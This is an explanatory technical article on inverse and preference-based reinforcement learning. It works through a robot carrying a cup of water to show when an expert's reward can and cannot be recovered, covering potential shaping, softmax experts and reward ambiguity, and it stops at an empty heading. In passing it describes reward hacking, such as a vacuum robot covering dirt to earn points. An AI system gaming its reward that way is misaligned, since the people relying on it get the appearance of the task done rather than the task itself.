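# Preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning when the expert's reward cannot be recovered

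## Teaching a machine a task without writing down its reward

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Somebody has to define that reward, usually as a formula in code, and for many tasks nobody knows what formula to write. Two families of methods rely instead on a person who knows the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, recordings of an expert doing the task. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) starts from a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Choosing between them becomes difficult when nobody can determine the reward behind the expert's behaviour, and the right response depends on why it can't be determined.

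Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of water across a cluttered table. Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the arm and its surroundings at one moment, including the angles of the joints, the tilt and speed of the cup, and the positions of the plates and the laptop. An *action* is a command to the motors for the next fraction of a second. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, so they include how the water sloshes. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a shorter piece of a trajectory.

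So far nothing in the model says what the arm is for. The *reward function* does that by giving a number to each step, higher being better, and the *return* of a trajectory adds the numbers up:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the starting step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

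### Why the reward is hard to write

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021) uses nearly the same example, a robot that moves a cup of water across a table to a person, as a case where the right reward is unclear. Reward values that look reasonable beforehand can still favour the wrong behaviour. A first attempt might give 10 points when the cup arrives, subtract 1 for each step on which water spills, and set γ to 0.95. A slow, dry carry that arrives at step 40 then has a return of about 1.29. A rushed carry that arrives at step 20 and spills at step 10 has a return of about 2.99, so training favours the spill. If the penalty is raised to 4, the dry carry wins, 1.29 to 1.19. But a slow carry that spills once, at step 20, now has a return of about −0.15, which is lower than the 0 for an arm that never touches the cup.

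Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the difficulty to four problems. One is the trade-off between objectives whose proper weights nobody knows, as in the arithmetic above. Another is reward hacking, where the machine collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. The third is reward shaping. A machine rewarded only on arrival has nothing to learn from at first, so designers add guidance, such as a bonus for each centimetre of progress. This guidance can conflict with the goal, since the shortest way across the table may pass over the laptop. Lastly, some events ought to carry an infinite penalty, but the standard algorithms can't handle one, so the designer picks a finite number. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues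 (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite a medical study that assigned a patient's death a value of −60.

A reward can also do harm by leaving something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. The places she has in mind have no lava, so her reward does not mention it, and the robot drives through lava when it is used in a place that has some.

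Language models now write and revise reward code, and their rewards typically outperform human ones, but the work remains trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems. Two of its authors rated the resulting behaviour by eye. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters are a small panel, but a policy scripted to hop along facing backwards earned a comparable score, which is further evidence against the humanoid reward. In a different simulation, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

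### What the person supplies and what the machine learns

The simplest alternative, *behavioural cloning*, uses no reward at all. A person supplies demonstrations, and the machine learns a policy from them by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. The fitted rule is already a policy, so no further step is needed. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list two early successes, the ALVINN driving system of 1989 and a program of 1992 that learned to fly in a simulator. The method's weakness is that the policy contains no description of the task's goal. If someone moves the laptop to a spot that no demonstration covered, the policy can choose an action only by resemblance to past cases.

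IRL starts from the same demonstrations but learns a reward function that would explain them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward then produces a policy. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes the usual loop, in which the algorithm guesses a reward, computes the best policy for it, adjusts the reward until the expert's trajectory scores higher than those of every policy found so far, and repeats. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a real version of the cup task, in which a robot had to hold a cup upright and keep it away from the space above electronics. The designers supplied about 95 yes-or-no features of the state, such as bands of distance to each object and whether the object was electronic, and the method used the demonstrations to set their weights. Learning a reward is attractive because "keep the cup level and away from electronics"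 is much shorter than a list of motor commands for every arrangement of the table, and it still applies when the arrangement changes.

In PbRL the machine produces the trajectories and the person only judges them, so the person need not be able to carry the cup. The arm tries the carry twice, and the person says which attempt was better. The algorithm updates its estimate of what the person likes and then its policy, and the arm tries again. Wirth and colleagues describe the goal as finding a policy that is as consistent as possible with the stated preferences.

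IRL can sometimes improve on the expert's demonstrations. Wirth and colleagues conclude from this difference that it cannot, because every trajectory comes from the expert and no new feedback arrives. But *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) models a *softmax expert*, who takes better actions more often and worse ones with small, predictable probabilities. From this expert's behaviour, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred rewards whose policies beat the expert by the expert's own standard. The gain depends on this model of the expert, because the method has to know how the expert errs before it can correct for the errors.

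### From scores to choices

A comparison contains no numbers. To get a numeric reward out of comparisons, a method needs a rule that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to short video clips of a machine's behaviour. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards along segment A, and R(B) the same for B, then

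P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose that in clip A the arm carries the cup around the laptop, for a total reward of 3, and in clip B it swings the cup over the keyboard, for a total reward of 2. Under the model, the chance that a person prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 would give the same figure. The chance is 50% when the totals are equal and 95% when A's total is 3 higher.

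Fitting a reward reverses this calculation. The algorithm starts with the observed choices and adjusts the reward to make them as probable as possible. The misfit for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. Here, the misfit is 0.31 if the person picks clip A and 1.31 if they pick B. Picking B changes the reward more because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

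The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the lead grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button whatever is on the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which keeps the predicted probability below 95% however large the lead. They also left out discounting, so a spill at the end of a clip counts as much as one at the beginning.

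The softmax expert of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis follows an equation of the same form, with single actions in place of segments and the expected return after each action in place of the total. Under these models, a demonstration and a comparison are both noisy choices that depend on an unseen reward. An expert giving a demonstration chooses from everything they could have done at that moment, while a person making a comparison chooses between the two clips on the screen.

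### Where the methods came from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. The main obstacle, which they called degeneracy, is that many rewards make the same policy optimal. As a heuristic, they chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the others. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a weaker goal. Their algorithm may never find the expert's reward, but it returns a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward.

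Two papers in the same 2011 conference volume moved from demonstrations to preferences. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had an expert rank whole behaviours, and tested this on one robot in a maze and on two robots that interact. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues (2011) learned to rank the actions available in each state. Both groups extended their work in 2012. Akrour and colleagues added a way to choose which behaviour to show the expert next, and Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a formal framework in which some pairs of trajectories cannot be ranked, for example when one is faster and the other spills less.

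Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey gave these scattered methods a common vocabulary, which most later work uses. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards with deep neural networks and trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgements. Many of the earlier methods could not have handled a task this complex. *SP3O* (2026) notes that they relied on restrictive conditions, such as a small set of possible states and actions or known transition dynamics.

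### Three ways to fail to recover a reward

People who write that an expert's reward "cannot be recovered" mean at least three different things, and the remedies differ.

*Nobody can demonstrate the task.* Akrour and colleagues consider swarms of robots, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, so the expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human's. The cup task may also be like this if the person can only drive the arm with a joystick and spills the cup every time. IRL then has no usable demonstrations to learn from, but someone who cannot produce a good carry can usually recognise one, and comparisons use that knowledge.

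*Many rewards fit the demonstrations.* Suppose the expert always carries the cup level and keeps it far from the laptop. If the route around the laptop happened to be the easy one, a reward that depends only on tilt may explain the recordings as well as one that depends on both tilt and distance from electronics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls such a reward *partially identifiable*, meaning that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy narrows it only to a set of candidates. More recordings of the same kind on the same table will not help, but recordings on a table where the easy route passes over the laptop might.

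*The model of the expert is wrong.* To infer reward from behaviour, an IRL method has to assume how reward produces behaviour, for instance that the expert acts optimally or is a softmax expert. Skalse and Abate argue that no such assumption will be entirely right for people, who discount the future in irregular ways and often avoid risk. If an expert moves slowly because of a sore shoulder, the algorithm may infer that the expert values slowness. Wirth and colleagues add that the true reward may depend on history. A person may mind the second spill much more than the first, and a reward that depends only on the present state cannot express this unless the state includes a count of spills. Extra data is least useful here, and may hurt, because it can make the algorithm more certain of a wrong answer.

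Comparisons have this last problem too, because the Bradley–Terry formula is also a model of a person. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers in their version to address one known error in the formula.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. If the goal is for a robot to imitate the expert, a false reward is good enough as long as it produces good carries, which is all that Abbeel and Ng promised. But learning what the expert cares about, or using the reward on a different table, requires a reward close to the true one.

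### The data and the reward are separate decisions

Preference-based methods sound like a way to do without numeric rewards, and mostly they are not. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most of them fit a reward model and then look for a policy that maximises it. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) follows the same recipe with a vision-language model in the place of the human judge. Other methods go from preferences to a policy with no reward in between. *RoDiF* (2026), for example, directly adjusts policies that generate a robot's motions by removing noise step by step. Demonstrations allow the same choice, so there are four combinations:

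| The person supplies | The method fits a reward first | The method fits the policy directly |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Inverse reinforcement learning | Behavioural cloning |
| Comparisons | PbRL with a reward model | PbRL without a reward model |

The survey by Wirth and colleagues describes another way to learn from comparisons: train a model to predict which of two actions the expert would prefer in a given state, without scoring either. When a method does fit numerical scores, they prefer to call the result a utility function rather than a reward function, partly because the expert's standard can change during the comparisons.

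The table's rows list the kinds of evidence, and its columns list what the method has to estimate. Someone who finds that too many rewards fit the demonstrations, and fits a reward to comparisons instead, still has to ask how many rewards fit the comparisons. Wirth and colleagues require only that the fitted reward have the same optimal policy as the true one.

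## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about the reward

A reward can remain only partially identifiable even with unlimited recordings and a correct model of the expert, as a simplified version of the cup task shows. The robot makes one choice at the start: it can go around the table, pass over a laptop, or drop the cup. Under the expert's true reward, these options have returns of 10, 4 and 0. An expert who always takes the best option goes around every time, so from a million recordings an algorithm can learn only that going around has the highest return. Returns of 10, 9.9 and −1,000 are equally consistent with the recordings, and so are returns of 10, 0 and 4, although an expert with that last reward would rather drop the cup than pass over the laptop.

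The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. We can rule this reward out with a slightly stronger assumption, that the expert takes every optimal action at least occasionally. If the reward were zero, some of the million carries would then end in a drop, but none do. Infinitely many other rewards pass this test. Knowing which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged helps to describe them.

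### Potential shaping

The best-known change of this kind starts by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. *Potential shaping* then adds to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the new state s′, minus the potential of the old one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, a carry might have two steps, from the start to a point halfway round the table and from there to delivery, with a discount factor of 0.9. The potential is 5 at the halfway point and 0 at the start and at delivery.

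| Step | Added reward | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Halfway to delivery | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 |

The two contributions cancel, so carrying the cup has the same return as before. But the shaped reward gives a bonus of 4.5 for getting halfway and a penalty of 5 for delivering the cup, so someone who read it might conclude that the expert dislikes deliveries.

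On a longer path, the potential of each state along the way is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ(start) remains, provided that the potential is zero wherever the task ends. Every policy that begins in the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition dynamics. A designer can therefore add a progress bonus of this form without conflicting with the goal. But someone inferring a reward from behaviour can't determine the potential, which leaves one unknown number for every state.

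### What an optimal expert reveals

When the expert is optimal, shaping is only part of the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible under several models of the expert. They assumed unlimited data, known transition dynamics, and finite numbers of states and actions, and let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state.

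Their optimal expert takes every optimal action with some positive probability. A reward R′ fits this expert's policy if and only if there is some function Ψ, which gives a number to each state, such that

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under the true reward. E stands for the average over the possible next states S′, and Ψ(s) acts as the best return available from s. To build a reward that fits, choose any value you like for each state. Then give each optimal action the reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action anything lower.

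Suboptimal actions can be worse by any amount. In the cup task, set Ψ to 10 at the start and 0 once the carry is over. Going around must then earn 10, while the laptop route and the drop may earn any two numbers below 10. An optimal expert therefore shows which actions are best in each state, but not how the others rank or how much worse they are. Ng and Russell's algorithms and Abbeel and Ng's both assume an optimal expert, so this result applies to them however many demonstrations they receive.

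So far we have assumed that the algorithm knows what the expert would do in every state. Real demonstrations cover only the states that the expert visits, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward is almost unconstrained in all other states. The only constraint is that leaving the visited states must never be better under that reward than staying among them.

For example, suppose a reward pays 3 for every step that the cup hovers above the laptop. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless hovering is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 once the cup is there, and 27 from one step earlier. That is more than the 10 for going around, so this reward contradicts the recordings. Now suppose the step that moves the cup over the laptop also gives a reward of −18. Moving there to hover is then worth 27 − 18 = 9, which is less than 10, so the reward fits the recordings. A robot trained on this reward would go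 around the laptop just like the expert, but if somebody nudged its arm over the laptop, it would stay there.

### What a softmax expert's mistakes reveal

A softmax expert gives away more, because the frequency of each mistake depends on the reward. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The expert's choices follow

P(a in state s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

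where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β is the inverse temperature. At zero the expert chooses at random, and as it grows the expert comes closer to being optimal.

With β = 0.5, the returns of 10, 4 and 0 give exponents of 5, 2 and 0, so the three options have weights of 148.4, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 0.9465, 0.0471 and 0.0064. The table compares the resulting expected counts with those under two rival rewards.

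| Option | Returns 10, 4, 0 | Returns 10, 0, 4 | Returns 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the table | 9,465 | 9,465 | 3,333 |
| Over the laptop | 471 | 64 | 3,333 |
| Drop the cup | 64 | 471 | 3,333 |

Going around is equally common under the first two rewards, so only the 5% of carries where the expert did something worse can distinguish them. The gaps between returns can also be calculated from the counts. The logarithm of 9,465/471 is 3, and dividing by 0.5 gives 6, the gap between the best return and the second best. The logarithm of 471/64 is 2, which gives the remaining gap of 4.

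The level of the returns stays unknown, because returns of 110, 104 and 100 would produce the same counts. Potential shaping has the same effect. It lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so the differences between actions, and therefore the expert's probabilities, do not change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, successor-state redistribution, which is explained in the next part of this section. They prove the same for a *maximum-entropy expert*, who maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. This expert's policy is also a softmax, but its Q includes future entropy bonuses.

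Both kinds of expert also give every action some probability, so unlimited recordings cover every state the robot could reach. The trick with the hovering cup no longer works, because the expert sometimes ends up over the laptop and the recordings show what happens next. Only the rewards of unreachable steps remain unconstrained.

These results assume unlimited data, but the informative events are rare. The chance of seeing no drop in 100 carries is about 53%. Informative events become even rarer as the expert gets better. At an inverse temperature of 5, the expert would pass over the laptop about once in ten trillion carries, so in practice the recordings would look like those of an optimal expert.

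The calculation also assumed that β = 0.5 was known. An expert with β = 1 and returns of 5, 2 and 0 produces the same counts. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that choices cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature. They follow the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1, so the rewards are measured relative to the randomness of the expert's choices.

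Finally, the expert's mistakes have to be of the kind the model predicts. Imagine an expert who is careful about the laptop but has slippery fingers, and who in 10,000 trials drops the cup 471 times and passes over the laptop 64 times. The softmax calculation gives a reward of 10 to doing neither, 0 to passing over the laptop and 4 to dropping the cup. This implies that the expert would rather drop the cup than risk the laptop, even though the drops are accidents.

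### Successor-state redistribution

An expert chooses an action, and the next state is then random among those the action can lead to. If the reward depends on the next state, the expert's choices depend only on the average reward over these possible states. *Successor-state redistribution* is any change to the reward that keeps this average the same for every state and action.

Suppose a cup set down near the edge of the table stays upright nine times in ten and otherwise topples. The true reward is 2 if it stays upright and −8 if it topples, which averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. A reward of 0 for an upright cup and 10 for a toppled one also averages 1. The expert would set the cup down near the edge equally often under either reward, so even unlimited recordings of a softmax expert are consistent with a reward that favors toppled cups. Skalse and colleagues show that even a list of the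 expert's Q values for every state and action would not distinguish such rewards. Any method that uses only quantities computed from those values therefore cannot distinguish them either.

The problem does not arise if the true reward depends only on the state and the action, because there is nothing to redistribute. It also does little harm when each action has only one possible outcome, since only the rewards for impossible steps can then vary. Many papers write the reward as a function of state and action from the start, so the quantity to be learned is the average over outcomes. This is harmless as long as the cup topples one time in ten, but it matters if the robot moves to a table where the odds are different.

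### The same problem in econometrics

Economists ran into this ambiguity before roboticists did. In *dynamic discrete choice*, they infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions, such as a bus company's choices about when to replace an engine. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and trace the identification results in economics to Hotz and Miller (1993).

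In the economists' model, the decision maker always chooses the best option after counting a private bonus or cost attached to each one. Only the decision maker can see these private terms, which change from one decision to the next. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look to an outsider like those of a softmax expert. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model and the maximum-entropy expert satisfy the same equations and produce the same distribution of trajectories. No amount of recorded behaviour can therefore show whether the 471 carries over the laptop in the cup task were noise in the expert's choices or were each made for a good reason that the camera missed.

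With 1,000 states and 5 actions, a reward that depends on the state and the action consists of 5,000 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 4,000 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The difference is one number per state, the same as the number of values in a potential. As Kang recounts, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity for rewards of this type, and Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for maximum-entropy experts in 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles and motor commands of a real robot arm, where the reward can also change freely on events that have zero probability.

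Economists usually supply the missing numbers by assumption. They choose one action in each state, the *anchor action*, and treat its reward as known, often as zero. The ratio between another action's probability and the anchor's gives the difference between their Q values. If the anchor's reward is zero, its Q value is the discounted value of the state it leads to. Combining this with the anchor's observed probability gives a set of equations with exactly one solution for the value of every state. Subtraction then gives the reward of every other action.

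Kang treats the anchor as a harmless normalisation because it does not restrict the behaviour that the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the fit is perfect. Both are right. Suppose the analyst sets the reward for holding still to zero everywhere and uses a discount factor of 0.9, but the expert's true reward for holding the cup still above the laptop is −2 per step. The method will assign a reward of 0 to hovering there, an extra −18 to moving over the laptop, and an extra +20 to moving away. If the cup moves in, hovers for one step and moves away, the true reward, discounted from the moment of entry, is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. The recovered reward gives the same total, −18 + 0.81 × 20 = −1.8. Watching the expert on this table therefore cannot reveal the error, even though the recovered reward is wrong about what the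 expert minds.

Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by letting the analyst fix the average reward over several actions in each state, instead of the reward of one. This too selects exactly one reward from the set. They also show that, without any anchor, the logarithm of the expert's policy is itself a reward that fits. In the cup task it gives the three options rewards of −0.055, −3.055 and −5.055. The gaps of 3 and 2 are the true gaps multiplied by the inverse temperature.

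This stand-in reward correctly measures how much better one policy is than another, provided that the transition dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The softmax expert's average return is 9.653, so a robot that always went around would gain 0.347. The logarithms give a gain of 0.173, which matches that figure, up to rounding, when divided by 0.5. The recordings can therefore be used to compare policies even though they don't determine the reward.

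Another remedy is to restrict what the reward may depend on, such as to the state alone, which rules out most potentials. For instance, the bonus of 4.5 for moving to the halfway point would go to the action that leads there and not to staying put, so a reward based only on the current state could not include it. Kang shows that state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if every non-constant potential would make the reward depend on the action. Whether that condition holds depends on the transition dynamics.

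Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method from 2017, aims to separate the reward from the potential using the data. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the machine's, and the classifier's score is the sum of a reward part and a shaping part. Kang shows that when training converges exactly and the transitions are deterministic, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which counting the expert's choices would also have given. To separate the reward from the potential, the reward must also depend only on the state, and the network of possible transitions must be sufficiently connected. If any of these conditions fails, including exact convergence, the shaping ambiguity returns.

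### Maximum margin and maximum entropy

In practice an algorithm has to output a single reward, so it needs a rule for choosing one from the set. Ng and Russell's heuristic, which separates the expert's policy from the others as sharply as possible, is a *maximum-margin* rule. The rewards must be bounded, or the margin could grow without limit. If the expert in the cup task always goes around and returns must lie between 0 and 10, the margin is largest when going around has a return of 10 and passing over the laptop and dropping the cup both have a return of 0. The recordings contain no evidence that those two outcomes are equally bad.

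Later versions of the maximum-margin method change which reward is chosen without adding evidence. Rawat and Rust describe a 2006 refinement by Ratliff and colleagues that requires a larger margin over behaviour that differs more from the expert's. If the designer's measure counts a drop as a bigger departure than a pass over the laptop, the drop may end up with the lower return because of that measure. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir that the maximum-margin reward is the most probable one for somebody who believed in advance that most rewards are zero or close to it. That belief may be sensible for many tasks, but it comes from the analyst.

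The *maximum-entropy* rule of Ziebart and colleagues was partly a response to another weakness of margins, which is that they treat a noisy, sometimes clumsy demonstration as a clear winner. It describes behaviour by features, such as whether the cup arrives. Among all the policies whose average features match the expert's, it selects the one with the highest entropy, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. That policy turns out to be a softmax policy for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm finds the weights by repeating three steps:

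1. Compute the softmax policy for the current weights.
2. Compute the average features that this policy would produce.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the expert has more of, and lower the weight of each feature that the expert has less of.

Suppose the two features are "the cup arrives" and "the cup passes over the laptop". The softmax expert from the earlier table averages 0.9936 on the first and 0.0471 on the second. With both weights at zero, the three options are equally likely and the averages are 0.667 and 0.333, so the algorithm raises the first weight and lowers the second until they reach 5 and −3. The returns are then 5, 2 and 0, which are the true returns in units of the expert's randomness. The method recovers the reward because the expert's mistakes reveal both gaps between the returns and the two features can represent the true reward.

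Neither condition is safe to assume. If the expert always goes around, the averages to match are 1 and 0, which no finite weights can produce. Starting from zero, the two weights move in opposite directions at the same rate and never converge. The laptop route and the drop therefore have equal returns after every update, a tie that the demonstrations don't support and that the maximum-margin rule also produced. If the expert makes informative mistakes but the designer forgot the laptop feature, the algorithm matches the arrivals perfectly but makes the two routes that arrive equally likely, so the robot passes over the laptop on about half of its carries.

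A short list of features can remove the ambiguity if the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for maximum-entropy methods with such rewards, the only weights that data cannot determine are those whose changes amount to potential shaping or affect only events of probability zero. When no such weights exist, the squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. But if the designer includes a progress bonus in the form of potential shaping, no number of demonstrations can determine its weight.

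Accurate predictions do not show that the rule picked the true reward. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues fitted a maximum-entropy model to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out paths. Every potential-shaped version of the fitted reward would have given the same predictions.

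## Deciding whether an ambiguous reward is good enough

A reward does not have to be the true one to be useful. Skalse and colleagues propose a test: ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Write f(R) for the data that an expert with reward R would produce, and g(R) for whatever the user wants to compute from the reward, such as a policy. If R* is the true reward, the data are sufficient when

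f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*), for every reward R′.

In the cup task, the true returns for going around the table, passing over the laptop and dropping the cup were 10, 4 and 0, but an optimal expert's recordings also fit returns of 10, 0 and 4. Either reward is good enough for a robot that will work on the same table, because going around is best under both. The recordings are not good enough if a stack of chairs blocks the way around. A robot trained on the true returns would then pass over the laptop, but one trained on the other returns would drop the cup and get a true return of 0 instead of 4.

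The table applies the test to the main uses of a reward, assuming unlimited recordings and a correct model of the expert.

| Intended use | Optimal expert | Softmax expert |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert on the same table | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Find the best policy on the same table | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Rank all policies on the same table | Not sufficient | Sufficient |
| Find the best policy under new dynamics | Not sufficient | Not sufficient in general |
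| Tell which events the expert minds | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |

### Copying the expert or improving on them

Someone who only wants to copy the expert can often skip the reward and use behavioural cloning. Training on any reward that fits leads back to the expert's policy, which cloning can learn directly from the recordings.

Cloning suffices if the dynamics stay the same, the expert's performance is good enough, and the recordings cover the states the robot will reach. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. A cloned policy that tilts the cup slightly too far enters states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that supervised learning of long-range behaviour is often difficult without a reward. With few recordings, a reward may therefore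 help the robot to generalise.

A reward is more clearly needed when the expert makes mistakes. The softmax expert from the previous section drops the cup 64 times in 10,000 carries, and a perfect clone would drop it at the same rate. A robot that fits a reward to those carries and optimises it would always go around. The remaining ambiguity is harmless here because neither potential shaping nor successor-state redistribution changes which policies are optimal.

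Training may not find the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The rewards that fit a softmax expert's behaviour differ only in these ways, so each of them ranks policies as the expert's true reward does.

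An optimal expert's behaviour leaves more ambiguity about the reward. Suppose the true reward is 10 for carrying a cup around a laptop, 4 for passing over the laptop and 0 for dropping the cup. An expert that always goes around is also optimal under a rival reward that swaps the last two values. Now suppose training can reach only two policies, which both go around on 90% of carries. On the rest, one passes over the laptop and the other drops the cup. Their average returns are 9.4 and 9.0 under the true reward, but 9.0 and 9.4 under the rival, so training on the rival selects the policy that drops cups.

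A correct ranking of policies also answers some questions about what a person values, such as whether they would rather have a fast robot or a careful one on this table. It doesn't show how they feel about a particular event. In the earlier example of a cup near the edge, one reward function gave 2 for an upright cup and −8 for a toppled one, while another gave 10 for upright and 0 for toppled. Both rank every policy identically, but only the first penalizes toppling.

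### Moving to new dynamics

A softmax expert gives the robot a better chance on the blocked table. The expert's occasional mistakes reveal that passing over the laptop is worth 4 more than dropping the cup, so the robot can choose correctly between them. But the command that used to take the arm around the table now presses it against a chair. That outcome was impossible before, so a reward can give it any value and still fit the recordings, and if that value is 50, the robot pushes against the chairs.

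Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If we assign any number to each state and action where the old and new dynamics differ, there is a reward whose averages under the new dynamics equal those numbers. That same reward fits the expert's behaviour under the old dynamics as well as the true reward does. The theorem covers every method that learns from something computable from Q values, such as the policy of an optimal or softmax expert.

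The cup near the edge shows why. On the old table it topples one time in ten, for a true average reward of 1. On a new table it topples one time in five, so the true average falls to 0. Call the fitted rewards u for an upright cup and t for a toppled one. To fit the old data and produce an average of 100 on the new table, they must satisfy

0.9u + 0.1t = 1 and 0.8u + 0.2t = 100.

The solution is u = −98 and t = 892. A solution exists for any target, not just 100, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. A robot using this reward would set cups down near the edge whenever it could.

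This matters for robots that learn in a simulator, where the dynamics differ slightly from the real ones in many states. But a slight difference has a large effect only if a reward is extreme. The average changes by t − u times the change in the probability of toppling. If the simulator's probability is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, t − u must be 99,000 for the average to reach 100. If the designer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the same error can change the average by at most 0.02. The theorem doesn't limit rewards, so its conclusion that nothing can be guaranteed is too pessimistic when a credible limit exists.

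The theorem also requires that the reward can vary with the next state, so it does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction usually doesn't limit someone designing a task, because they can add states that record the outcomes. Someone inferring a reward from data, however, would be assuming that the expert's reward has this form, which may be false.

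Even true potential shaping can cause trouble when the robot's dynamics change. In the earlier anchor-action example, a wrong anchor added −18 for moving over the laptop and +20 for moving away, which cancelled out on the expert's table. If the arm has a worn motor and half of its attempts to move away fail, every attempt still earns 20, including the failed ones. Repeated attempts are then worth 20 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 36.4, so a visit adds −18 + 0.9 × 36.4 = 14.7. This is enough to make the robot move over the laptop instead of going around it.

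### Adding experts, environments or assumptions

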